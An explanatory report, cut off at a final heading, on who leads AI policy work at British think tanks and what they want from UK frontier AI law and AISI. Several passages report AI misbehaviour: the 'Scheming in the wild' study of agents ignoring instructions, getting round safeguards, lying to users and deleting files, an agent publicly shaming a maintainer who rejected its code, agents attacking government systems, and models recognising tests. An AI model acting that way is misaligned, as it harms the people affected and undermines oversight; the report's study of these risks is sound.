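# Who leads AI policy work at British think tanks, and what they want

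## Who leads AI work at the eight think tanks, and what are they trying to influence?

Think tanks are research organisations that try to change public policy. They publish reports, give evidence to Parliament and brief ministers and officials, but have no formal power. Eight of them regularly try to shape how the United Kingdom governs artificial intelligence (AI): the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Ada Lovelace Institute, Demos, the Tony Blair Institute, Policy Exchange, Onward, Chatham House and the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI).

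Much of the current argument concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The UK has no law specifically about it, but a government body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tests advanced models with the consent of the companies that build them. Two questions remained open in December 2026. One was whether Parliament should give AISI or another body statutory powers, for instance to demand access to a model or halt its release. The other was whether to pass an AI bill, a law on frontier AI that successive governments have discussed but not passed.

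These are the people in charge of AI work at each organisation as of 5 December 2026, with the date each was last confirmed in post.

| Think tank | AI lead | Post | In post since | Predecessor | Latest confirmation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Hamish Hobbs | Director of AI Policy | Unconfirmed | Jess Whittlestone | April 2026 |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Gaia Marcus | Director | June 2024 | Carly Kind, then Francine Bennett (interim) | June 2026 |
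| Demos | Hannah Perry | Interim Director, Demos Digital | Unconfirmed | Elizabeth Seger, as Director of Digital Policy | July 2026 |
| Tony Blair Institute | Jakob Mökander | Director of Science and Technology Policy | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Undated |
| Policy Exchange | Unconfirmed | – | – | – | – |
| Onward | Unconfirmed | – | – | – | – |
| Chatham House | Alex Krasodomski | Director, Digital Society Programme | 2022 or later | Unconfirmed | June 2026 |
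| RUSI | Unconfirmed | – | – | – | – |

There are gaps for Policy Exchange, Onward and RUSI because no current name is certain. Any of the three may have someone in charge of AI whose job title does not include it.

### The people and their posts

The five named people do quite different jobs. Marcus runs an organisation that works only on data and AI. Hobbs runs one policy area at an organisation that also studies other extreme risks. Krasodomski leads a research programme at a large foreign-affairs institute, Perry is interim head of a digital policy unit, and Mökander covers science and technology generally.

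Marcus came to the Ada Lovelace Institute from the civil service. Her last job there, according to the institute, was deputy director in the Spatial Data Unit of the department then responsible for housing and local government. Before that she was Head of National Data Strategy at the culture department and worked on civil service reform at the Cabinet Office. Tim Gardam, chief executive of the Nuffield Foundation, the charity behind the institute, cited her experience inside and outside government in the foundation's *Gaia Marcus appointed as new Director of the Ada Lovelace Institute*. In June 2026, the *Gaia Marcus* page of SDR UK, a public programme for data research, still listed her as director.

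Hobbs has also worked in government, mainly outside Britain. The OECD's *Hamish Hobbs* page, which predates his present job, lists him as a former adviser to the Prime Minister of Australia. He then researched long-term risks at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and later joined Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. There he supported the OECD's foresight unit on AI, biotechnology and other emerging risks. In April 2026 GovAI's *Hamish Hobbs* page listed him as Director of AI Policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Many web pages still list Jess Whittlestone, the first person to hold that job, but they are out of date. By April 2026 GovAI listed her as a Senior Adviser on AI Policy at the same organisation.

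Demos is the hardest of the five to characterise. Its AI governance work sits in a unit called Demos Digital, formerly the Centre for the Analysis of Social Media (CASM), according to the *Demos* entry in Mapping the Arts and Humanities, a directory of research bodies. The *Hannah Perry* page at Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, listed her as the unit's interim director in July 2026. Her background is more in the supply of reliable information than in frontier AI. In 2025 she led the launch of the Epistemic Security Network, a coalition that wants to protect democracy from the corruption of public information. She has also studied how well Community Notes, the corrections that users write on the social network X, worked during riots.

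In October 2026 Demos was recruiting again, advertising for an *Associate Director (Digital Policy)*. Elizabeth Seger used to hold a similar title, so the appointment may settle who leads the work. But an associate director could equally report to Perry or to a permanent successor, and no name had emerged by early December.

Seger is now Senior Policy Advisor, AI Policy & Governance, at the Tony Blair Institute, according to its *Elizabeth Seger* page. She covers democratic resilience, cyber-security and policy on open-source AI (models that developers publish for others to use and modify). An OECD profile, *Elizabeth Seger*, adds that she leads the institute's work on global AI governance. Mökander, whose academic research was on how to audit AI systems, has the broader post, so Seger is not the institute's overall AI lead. In early 2024 she was director of CASM, according to the Carnegie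 Council's *Elizabeth Seger* page. Tech Policy Press' *Elizabeth Seger* page lists her as Associate Director (Digital Policy and AI) and co-leader of Demos Digital, and she was Director of Digital Policy by the time she left Demos. The Tony Blair Institute also planned to open an AI centre in autumn 2026, but the name of its head remains unconfirmed.

Krasodomski made a similar move some years earlier. He gave evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Democracy and Digital Technologies (2019), under the name Krasodomski-Jones, while he was director of CASM. According to Chatham House's *Alex Krasodomski* page, he was also research director at Demos until 2022 and co-founded an AI start-up, CASM Technology. His programme at Chatham House studies AI, emerging technology and the concentration of technological power, with attention to what governments could feasibly agree on. Two of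 the people who now work on international AI governance at larger think tanks therefore came from the same small unit at Demos.

Another link between these careers is GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), a research organisation that began in Oxford. Hobbs and Whittlestone are affiliates, and Seger worked there before she joined Demos. Jade Leung helped to found GovAI and later worked for OpenAI. On 23 September 2026 the government made her vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to its AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). So some of the people who lobby AISI, and some who run it, learned the subject in the same place. That probably makes it easier for them to talk to each other, but it also makes their agreement somewhat weaker evidence than agreement among people who had reached the same view separately.

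### What kind of organisations they are, and who pays

The Ada Lovelace Institute belongs to the Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that mainly funds research on education, welfare and justice. The foundation set it up in 2018 and provides its core funding, so it depends less than most think tanks on funding for individual projects. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is newer and has a narrower focus. Tom Whittaker, a lawyer who summarised one of its reports, describes it in *Preparing for AI Emergencies* as an independent think tank whose mission is to improve the world's resilience to extreme risks. Its money comes largely from philanthropists, some of whom give specifically to reduce such risks.

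Demos, founded in 1993, calls itself cross-party. It raises much of its income project by project, from foundations, companies and public bodies. AI features throughout its work on democracy and public services. Its two most recent publications on the subject are *Work in Progress* (October 2026), which is about upgrading democracy in the age of AI, and *Digital Devolution* (November 2026), which connects the technology with the transfer of power away from central government.

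The Tony Blair Institute is a different sort of organisation from the other seven. The former prime minister founded it in 2016 as a not-for-profit company, and it publishes research and also advises governments in many countries. Its largest known backer is the foundation of Larry Ellison, who co-founded the software company Oracle. Because Oracle sells computing capacity to AI developers, critics can ask whether this funding influences the institute when it recommends faster adoption of AI. The institute says donors do not decide its policies.

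Policy Exchange (2002) and Onward (2018) are centre-right think tanks with close ties to the Conservative Party, which has been in opposition since 2024. Both rely on donations and sponsorship. Policy Exchange has long declined to publish a full list of its donors, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its money, if any, comes from technology companies.

Chatham House, formally the Royal Institute of International Affairs, dates from 1920. RUSI, which specialises in defence and security, dates from 1831. Both get income from members, governments, companies and foundations, including the defence industry in RUSI's case. Neither takes positions as an institution, and authors write under their own names. In *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), Krasodomski argues that Britain should use its presidency of the G20 to seek global guardrails. That view is his own, and a colleague is free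 to publish the opposite, whereas Marcus speaks for the Ada Lovelace Institute when calling for a law.

### The policy they are trying to change

AISI is the starting point for nearly every proposal the eight think tanks make about frontier AI. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Labour government renamed it in February 2025. It checks models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards before release. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way and with attracting technical talent to government at below private-sector salaries. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies.

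All of this depends on voluntary access, meaning that companies let AISI test their models without being legally required to. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think this arrangement is under threat because AISI relies on the goodwill of a few laboratories. AISI is also not a regulator, so if it finds a serious problem, it can tell the company and ministers but cannot stop the model's release.

Labour came to office under Keir Starmer in July 2024 promising to legislate for the most powerful AI models, but Starmer's government never introduced the bill. In a June 2026 debate, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes of Richmond was still asking ministers how they assessed the case for a law on AI across all sectors (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

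Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026 and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Science and innovation went to the business department, while the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. (AISI's website still placed it in the abolished department at the end of November.) The reorganisation changed whom think tanks had to lobby, but the government's answer stayed the same at first.

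Pressure for a law grew on 14 September, when MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The report called the legal position patchy and confused, with many regulators and nobody to co-ordinate them. The committee wanted a dedicated AI law. *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose* (Heaton, 2026) reports that it also wanted a single independent regulator to enforce that law. The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress in everyday uses of AI. Frontier AI is a different problem, although one bill could cover both.

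Narayan did not commit himself. In a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, he wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). A few days later he was urging countries to "harden and build defenses", according to the headline of Ahmed (2026). Defences against attack are compatible with a law on developers, but they are a different priority.

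Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened a long-term inquiry on 13 October by hearing from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who said they had left over safety concerns. It then heard from representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, followed by AISI and senior officials. In *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee also undertook to examine new protections proposed for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. An AI clause in that bill would be the quickest route to legislation, because the government already intends to pass the bill.

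The committee's first report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), came out on 18 November. It identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework:

1. The government has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
2. No statutory powers guarantee access to models.
3. Nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims.
4. Controls are too weak on training, on containment and on the use of models inside a company before release.
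5. Developers need not produce evidence of safety before they release a model.
6. Developers need not report incidents.
7. The government lacks powers to restrict or halt deployment.
8. Safeguards are insufficient for releases that nobody can reverse, such as the publication of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work).
9. People who suffer harm have inadequate means of redress.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

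The list can be used to measure how far any think tank wants to go. A power to demand access would turn AISI's present practice into a legal right. A power to halt deployment is a much bigger step, because somebody would have to become a regulator, and if that were AISI, it might lose its good relations with the laboratories. The committee did not think domestic law would be enough. It wanted targeted legislation alongside a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, and so largely outside the reach of British law.

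Eleven days later, the warning came from inside government, when AISI's directors wrote to the Prime Minister on 29 November (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read two passages aloud to MPs the next day, and Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They stressed their uncertainty, but thought that if development continued on its current course, AI might outpace people's ability to supervise it, and serious harm could follow. People in the field call this risk loss of control, meaning that nobody can reliably oversee, correct or stop an AI system. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls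 for global action* (2026), the directors also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that these would work on more powerful systems.

One piece of their evidence was OpenAI's estimate, reported by Faisal (2026) in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, that its research agents' usage in September was worth about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. This shows how heavily the company relies on AI for research. It does not show how much faster the research goes, and the directors seem right to be uncertain about that.

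Burnham's response on 30 November was to propose four guardrails for international agreement, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks. Burnham told MPs that these experts might work inside the laboratories.
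- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on this basis during Britain's presidency in 2027, and he will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. Byrne told him the principles echoed the committee's report, and the two do overlap on incident reporting and independent checks. But Burnham announced no AI bill and no statutory powers for AISI. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation, so access remains voluntary.

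The domestic measures Burnham did announce were mostly about cyber-attacks. He said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined, and that AI tools appeared to have enabled a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. The Budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will tighten the rules for essential services, extend them to data centres and managed IT providers, and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. The Prime Minister's Office promised an amendment, but only to review whether the rules should cover government services, and mentioned no duty on AI developers.

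The government will publish a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December, and AISI is due to propose international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency.

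## What do the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Demos want from AI law?

Since at least September 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience has wanted the government to have new powers over AI companies during a crisis. The guardrails that Burnham proposed on 30 November include no such powers. The Ada Lovelace Institute is more interested in a regulator that would cover much more than frontier AI, and Demos worries most about elections and the information people rely on.

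### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is concerned first with extreme risks. Jess Whittlestone, then its head of AI policy, co-wrote its submission to the Commons science committee, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry*. The submission argued that Britain could lead the world in managing such risks, but might need cross-sector regulation that anticipated problems.

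By 2024 the centre had moved on to a more practical problem. Nobody in government had a full picture of how AI was going wrong. Shaffer Shane proposed that the science department build a system for collecting incident reports, starting with the most urgent gap and eventually, perhaps, covering every UK regulator. The proposal was broad for an organisation that studies catastrophes. According to UKAuthority's *Thinktank advocates reporting system for AI incidents*, the centre wanted officials to know about failures of AI in public services, bias in models, and harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists, as well as deliberate misuse.

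The September 2025 report on AI emergencies took the next step, from knowing about an incident to being able to act on it. As Nathan Gevao quotes it in a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis", and the voluntary commitments it relies on are "imperfect and fragile". The report's author was Tommy Shaffer Shane, whom TIME described as the centre's director of AI policy. (That would put him in the post between Whittlestone and Hobbs.) He made 34 proposals for the AI bill, within a framework modelled on the UK's approach to biological security. It has four objectives:

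- Anticipation: the government gets access to information about threats from frontier AI, so that it can assess risks and plan for them.
- Prevention: government and companies manage the threats they already know about, in proportion to the risk.
- Preparation: officials regularly rehearse their response, with the leading AI companies taking part.
- Response: the government has strong legal powers to make companies act quickly.

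If an AI agent began to disrupt hospital computers, these proposals would require the developer to report the incident if it was serious. Officials could then compel the company to hand over information, direct its response and, if necessary, restrict access to the model. At present they would have to look for a suitable power in older laws. Shaffer Shane told TIME that ministers might pull levers and find them "not really attached to anything" while the hours went by. One such law is presumably the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows temporary emergency regulations. In *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026), the lawyer John Buyers mentions that act among the general laws that might apply, and adds that Britain has nothing aimed specifically at frontier models.

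TIME presented the plan as an alternative to regulating the models themselves. The European Union roughly takes that regulatory approach, and the Trump administration dislikes it. Shaffer Shane accepted that Britain would probably end up with "more dangerous models more widely deployed than you would ideally want". That sounds a little more fatalistic than the plan is, since prevention is one of its four objectives, but the plan clearly emphasises coping with an emergency. A government nervous of Washington could adopt most of it without telling American companies how to build their products.

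Emergency powers of the kind the centre wants would do little about models whose weights are public, except where a company in Britain was hosting them. A company can cut off access to a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that Chinese developers are releasing more and more models in this form, and that these are cheap and easy to adopt but hard to control after release.

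The centre has also tried to find out how often AI systems already misbehave outside the laboratory. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) looked for cases of scheming, defined as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what the developer or deployer intended. Most previous evidence came from experiments, where a model may realise it is being tested and change its behaviour. Experiments also cannot show how common a behaviour is in ordinary use, so the researchers searched X, where people often post screenshots of AI systems doing something alarming.

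The researchers collected about 3.39 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI and included either an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. They used a cheap language model to discard 94.6% of them and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, to score the remaining 183,420 on a scale that went up to 9. Of these, 895 scored at least 5. After removing duplicates, they had 698 incidents, with 65 in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase.

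The highest-scoring incident, the only one to get an 8, involved an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When the maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the code, the agent wrote and published a blog post shaming him. The agent's owner later published its instructions, which had not called for anything like this. The researchers found no catastrophic incidents, but they did find systems that ignored direct instructions, got round safeguards and lied to users.

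The researchers considered whether the 4.9-fold rise simply reflected people talking about AI more. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, and posts expressing a negative reaction to AI rose 1.3-fold. But neither figure measures how many agents people were using. If five times as many people give agents access to their files, about five times as many will probably lose some, even if the agents are no worse. I therefore think the study is good evidence that these behaviours occur in real use, but much weaker evidence that models are becoming more inclined to scheme.

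The scores should also be read with some caution, because 516 of the 698 incidents got a 5, the lowest score that counted, which allows for partial evidence, minor misbehaviour or some doubt about credibility. The total also includes misbehaviour that the system made no attempt to hide, so the study's own term, "scheming-related", is more accurate than "scheming". The scoring itself seems reasonable. On a test set of 52 posts, Claude's agreement with the consensus of two human experts was 0.77 (1 would be perfect), and the experts' agreement with each other was 0.70. Screenshots can still be fake. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their data to the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report side effects of medicines, because individual reports may be wrong but a sudden spike is worth investigating.

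OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that the centre's Loss of Control Observatory recorded over 300 incidents in July, nearly double the June figure. If the observatory counts in the same way as the earlier study, June had only about half as many incidents as the month to 12 March, so the numbers have gone both up and down, and "record surge" gives a misleading impression of the trend.

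AISI funds the observatory, so the centre works with AISI and also lobbies on its future, and it may benefit when it recommends more spending on monitoring. The centre's 2025 proposals would give the emergency powers to the government, and AISI could keep testing models without becoming a regulator. This would avoid some of the damage to AISI's relations with the laboratories, although companies might still become more guarded if their test results could lead to an emergency order.

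### The Ada Lovelace Institute

The Ada Lovelace Institute has long been uneasy about how narrowly the government defines AI safety. In 2023, when Carly Kind was its director and Sunak was preparing his AI Safety Summit, it argued that discussions of frontier AI must involve the people the technology affects. It also helped edit the report of the AI Fringe, a series of events around the summit that brought in other voices and subjects.

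Gaia Marcus has kept to that line and seems to put more emphasis on the power of technology companies. Her introduction to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Strategy 2025–28* (September 2025) describes people who fear that AI threatens humanity's survival and think this matters more than any harm it does now, and others who think AI is a trivial novelty. Marcus expects each of these accounts to "prove to be incomplete". She accepts that AI's abilities could accelerate very rapidly within years or decades, but notes that experts disagree about whether artificial general intelligence is achievable. One of the strategy's four objectives is to find ways to spread power and opportunity more widely, because a few companies control the resources modern AI depends on.

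Parts of the strategy quickly became outdated. In September 2025 it described AI as "positioned as being on the verge" of acting autonomously. A year later, according to Breese, agents from American laboratories had carried out cyber-attacks on government bodies in several countries, including one by an OpenAI agent on an Australian public health system.

Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the institute, rejected the idea that an agent could be to blame for those attacks. He told Breese that they were the result of people developing and deploying software, "regardless of intent". Developers and deployers "are the only actors capable of holding responsibility", because nobody else could have changed the outcome. The argument is convincing in this case, where OpenAI was both, and a lawyer in the same article thought that an agent probably could not be liable for fraud in Britain anyway.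 It is harder to apply when one company builds a model and another deploys it. Under the strategy's principle for that case, whoever is best able to manage a risk should have the incentive and the power to do so. The Joint Committee on Human Rights reached much the same view in September 2026, when it complained that large developers could pass liability on to weaker companies that used their products.

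The Ada Lovelace Institute's main point about testing is that a good result in a laboratory is little guide to what happens in a hospital or a school. It found that there was often too little evidence to know whether AI systems worked as intended, or in which settings, and that public services relied too heavily on what the industry told them. Its May 2026 report, *Measuring Up*, was similarly sceptical about regulation, arguing that policymakers had produced plenty of principles, frameworks and voluntary commitments but had paid far less attention to whether these could work in practice (Horton, 2026, *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*). The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has pointed out a different limit of tests, which is that a model might recognise them.

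This explains why the institute wants more than a stronger AISI. In 2024, it used *Safety first?* to rethink AISI's role within a wider system of governance, and it was also calling for mandatory independent safety assessment. In practice, mandatory assessment would require developers to give access to their models, because nobody can assess a model that its developer is free to withhold. Even full access for AISI would not fix the gaps elsewhere. In Computer Weekly, Birtwistle gave the example of education regulators, which have no explicit remit over technology in schools.

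The institute can claim public support for this. In its nationally representative poll, published in late 2025, 89% of people supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, and most did not trust companies to regulate themselves. An earlier survey of 3,513 UK residents, conducted with the Alan Turing Institute and published in March 2025, found that 72% would be more comfortable with AI if there were laws and regulation, up from 62% two years before. In the same survey, 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of a seriously harmful product. These majorities show that the public wants somebody in charge, but not whether that should be AISI, a new body or the existing regulators. It is also easier to favour a regulator in a survey than to accept the delays and costs that come with one.

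### Demos

Demos came to AI through its work on democracy. It is mainly concerned with what it calls epistemic security, a society's ability to produce, share and use reliable information. Voters may see a convincing fake recording of a candidate the night before an election, and if fakes become common, politicians can dismiss genuine recordings as false. In *Epistemic Security 2029* (2025), Elizabeth Seger, Hannah Perry and a colleague treated epistemic security as a problem for the whole supply of information, from local journalism to social media, and set the next general election as the deadline for addressing it.

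A model can do this kind of damage without being particularly advanced, so testing only the most capable ones would miss much of what worries Demos. Loss of control has been a smaller part of its work. Demos has also said less about AISI than the other two have, and has not been prominent in the argument over AISI's statutory powers.

Demos's work on open models comes closer to the frontier debate. Seger had already argued, while at GovAI, that some highly capable models might be too dangerous to publish. At Demos she helped write *Open Horizons* (2024), which looked for options between complete openness and complete secrecy. For example, a developer can publish some parts of a system and withhold others, or let outside researchers study a model without giving them its weights. This is directly relevant to the Commons committee's worry about irreversible releases, and it is arguably Demos's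 most useful contribution to policy on frontier AI. Seger has since left, and it is unclear how much of this work will continue.

In 2026 Demos called for a declaration on digital rights. A declaration can commit a government to principles but doesn't normally give anyone a right to sue. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recommended a digital rights framework with "protections and remedies", which would be much stronger. Demos could reasonably see a declaration as the first step towards such a framework.

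### Do catastrophic risks crowd out present harms?

The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience are on different sides of an argument dating back to at least the 2023 summit. Critics of the focus on catastrophe say it uses up political attention that should go to the harm AI does now. Birtwistle made this case in October 2025, in published evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. Ministers had said their planned AI bill would cover "tomorrow's models, not today's", and he expected it to be too narrow to deal even with systems such as ChatGPT. If the bill had passed, ministers could have said they had regulated AI, and campaigners might have waited years for another.

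Peers had raised a similar complaint earlier. Birtwistle is listed as a witness in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). The committee later concluded that policy was too narrowly focused on safety, according to Research Live's *UK 'too focused on safety' in AI and LLM policy, says Lords* (2024). It wanted more work on near-term security and societal risks, but it also wanted the government to do more to seize AI's opportunities, so it only partly agreed with the institute.

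The centre's best reply is that the two kinds of harm are often the same problem at different scales. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe coding agents that got round safeguards and deleted people's files, and worry about similar behaviour in a military system or a power grid. A duty to report incidents would help with both, and the centre's 2024 proposal explicitly covered bias and failures in public services. The centre also draws on Covid-19, when neglecting an unlikely disaster did enormous harm.

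That reply works well for reporting but less well for emergency powers. A minister would not declare an emergency because an algorithm wrongly refused somebody housing or benefits. That person needs an explanation, a way to appeal and perhaps compensation. The centre's 2025 plan was not meant to provide any of these.

Ten organisations and experts pressed this side of the case in a letter to Burnham on 17 November 2026. They included Big Brother Watch, Privacy International and the Open Rights Group. They complained that the government had missed its deadline of 14 November to answer the Joint Committee on Human Rights, and they asked for an AI bill that would:

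- place mandatory obligations on everyone involved in developing and using AI;
- ban uses that are incompatible with human rights;
- guarantee an independent regulator with enough power and money;
- ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI;
- contain no exemptions that weaken people's rights.

None of the three think tanks signed the joint letter. The Ada Lovelace Institute's absence is a little surprising because it agrees with much of the list, but organisations have various reasons for not signing joint letters. None of the three appeared before the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 13 October, according to the witness list in the committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). Whether any of them sent written evidence is unconfirmed.

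The critics get some support from the timing that autumn, when Burnham's government let the deadline on human rights pass and then made a major announcement about frontier AI two weeks later. But the announcement didn't include an AI bill, and people worried about catastrophe have been waiting for one as long as the critics have. Both causes seem to compete more with economic growth than with each other. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that the government had concentrated on AI's benefits for growth, and Birtwistle said in Computer Weekly that the government's AI plan was ambitious about adoption but contained little about reducing risks. If the two camps want to work together, mandatory incident reporting is probably the easiest place to start.

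## How do the Tony Blair Institute, Policy Exchange and Onward weigh growth against risk?

Some AI enthusiasts also support mandatory incident reporting. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) included it among the subjects a frontier AI bill should cover. But the institute mostly warns governments against adopting AI too slowly, and Policy Exchange has given ministers a similar warning. Onward's current position is unconfirmed.

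### The Tony Blair Institute

The institute was more alarmed about frontier AI in 2023 than its recent work suggests. In *A New National Purpose*, published that June, Blair and Hague (2023) listed existential risk among the dangers, because badly designed systems cleverer than people might seize control to pursue their objectives. They wanted governments to discuss international bans on capabilities such as strategic deception and self-replication. They also thought that highly capable agents, systems that act rather than advise, might prove too dangerous to develop.

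At the same time, they wanted Britain to have far more computing power of its own. They asked for 30,000 AI accelerators (specialised chips) for public research, ten times the planned number. They also wanted an exascale supercomputer, which performs a billion billion calculations a second, within a year instead of by 2026. They estimated that under the existing plan, the entire British state would have roughly as much computing power in 2026 as OpenAI had needed to train GPT-4 in 2022. Anyone seeking a large share of the new capacity would have had to show they would use it responsibly.

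Their most ambitious proposal was a national laboratory with the working name Sentinel. AISI, which opened five months later, resembles it in some ways:

| | Sentinel, as Blair and Hague proposed it | AISI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work | Test, interpret and contain the most capable models, and look for safer designs | Tests advanced models and their safeguards |
| Access to models | Voluntary pledges, possibly a legal duty later | Voluntary |
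| Money | Enough to work at the cutting edge; Google DeepMind's budget of about £1 billion a year was the reference point | £400 million until the end of the decade, on 2024 plans |
| Role in regulation | The "brain" of a UK regulator and an international one | None |
| Other countries | Could join the laboratory | Ten have set up similar bodies |

Blair and Hague can't take all the credit for AISI, because the government had already launched its forerunner, the Foundation Model Taskforce, in April 2023. They supported the taskforce and wanted its head to report directly to the prime minister. They also wanted an AI regulator "in the medium term", working closely with Sentinel, because, they argued, nobody yet knew how to regulate such systems and the rules would have to develop along with the research.

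By September 2024 Labour was drafting its bill, and the institute's advice had become more cautious and more detailed. Jakob Mökander wrote the 2024 paper with a colleague and four university researchers. They proposed binding duties for well-resourced developers only. The starting point was a set of promises that 16 companies had made at a summit in Seoul that year:

- to assess the risks of a frontier system throughout its life;
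- to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable;
- to explain how they would keep risks within those thresholds;
- to have a procedure ready in case a model exceeded them.

Mökander and the co-authors thought some of these promises would work badly as law, so they did not want ministers simply to copy them into an Act. They preferred an Act that set out principles and let officials and expert bodies decide which models it covered and how much access testers should get.

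They wanted Parliament to make AISI legally independent of ministers and give it a purely technical job. Their model was the National Data Guardian, who issues guidance on health data while a separate regulator enforces the law. AISI would publish reports on whether companies were complying, and ministers could penalise those that were not. They did not want AISI to become a regulator, because they feared companies would then stop trusting it.

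They thought a new regulator could wait because safety standards were immature and the need for one was not yet clear. They also expected setting one up to take several years, which seems to be a reason to decide early, at least if there is a fair chance that Britain will eventually need one.

Mökander also co-wrote the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (January 2026), which addresses governments worldwide. AI sovereignty means a country's ability to use and govern AI without depending wholly on foreign companies or governments. Many governments have tried to get it by building everything at home, which the paper calls too slow, too expensive and, for most countries, impossible. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15%.

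The Tony Blair Institute's press release *AI isolationism "would be a mistake"* (2026) summarises the accompanying paper's alternative to isolationism as "Control, Steer, Depend". A government should control things like sensitive data and critical public services. It can steer other parts of the market through regulation, procurement and standards. For frontier models it will usually have to depend on foreign suppliers, so it should negotiate good terms and avoid relying on only one. The paper's first recommendation is to secure access to frontier models and computing power, and its second is to speed up adoption.

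In 2023, Blair and Hague worried that Britain relied too heavily on one American-owned company, Google DeepMind, and wanted a public laboratory to balance the power of private ones. The 2026 paper, by contrast, accepts most of that dependence and tries to manage it. A dependent government will find it harder to threaten an American developer with a ban, because it needs the developer's products. The paper argues that a country can gain bargaining power by becoming indispensable at something. AISI might be Britain's best candidate, since safety organisations in many countries already use its testing tools, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

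The Tony Blair Institute's *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* (July 2026) cites the institute's own polling, in which 45% of British adults saw AI as a risk to society and 16% as an opportunity. It criticises bans and moratoriums, mainly on new data centres, as knee-jerk responses, and says that not every country needs a comprehensive AI law. The institute would prefer governments to build up AI assurance, meaning testing, auditing and certification that give others grounds to trust an AI system. This would require accredited auditors, agreed standards, training for assurance staff and some oversight by regulators.

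*AI-Assurance Ecosystems*, a separate 2026 paper, is devoted to the idea. The Tony Blair Institute's *Shaping policy & debate* page presents assurance as a way to increase trust and economic growth. The July article applies it to hiring, health care, welfare and policing, which are closer to the Ada Lovelace Institute's concerns than to fears about loss of control. Both institutes think companies' promises are not enough, but the Ada Lovelace Institute wants mandatory independent assessment, while the Tony Blair Institute has more faith in a market where companies compete to prove their systems are trustworthy.

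Elizabeth Seger's views on AISI's powers are harder to establish, and it is unconfirmed whether she agrees with Mökander that AISI should never regulate. The Tony Blair Institute describes her job as supporting innovation while dealing with the risks of advanced systems. In May 2026 she co-wrote *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security*, which the OECD published on its AI site.

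So is any change in the institute's position during autumn 2026. The July article said AI had not yet had its equivalent of Chernobyl. The attacks by AI agents on government bodies came to light in September, and AISI's directors wrote to Burnham in late November. Neither was a disaster on that scale, but both would be good reasons for the institute to review its 2024 advice.

### Funding and influence

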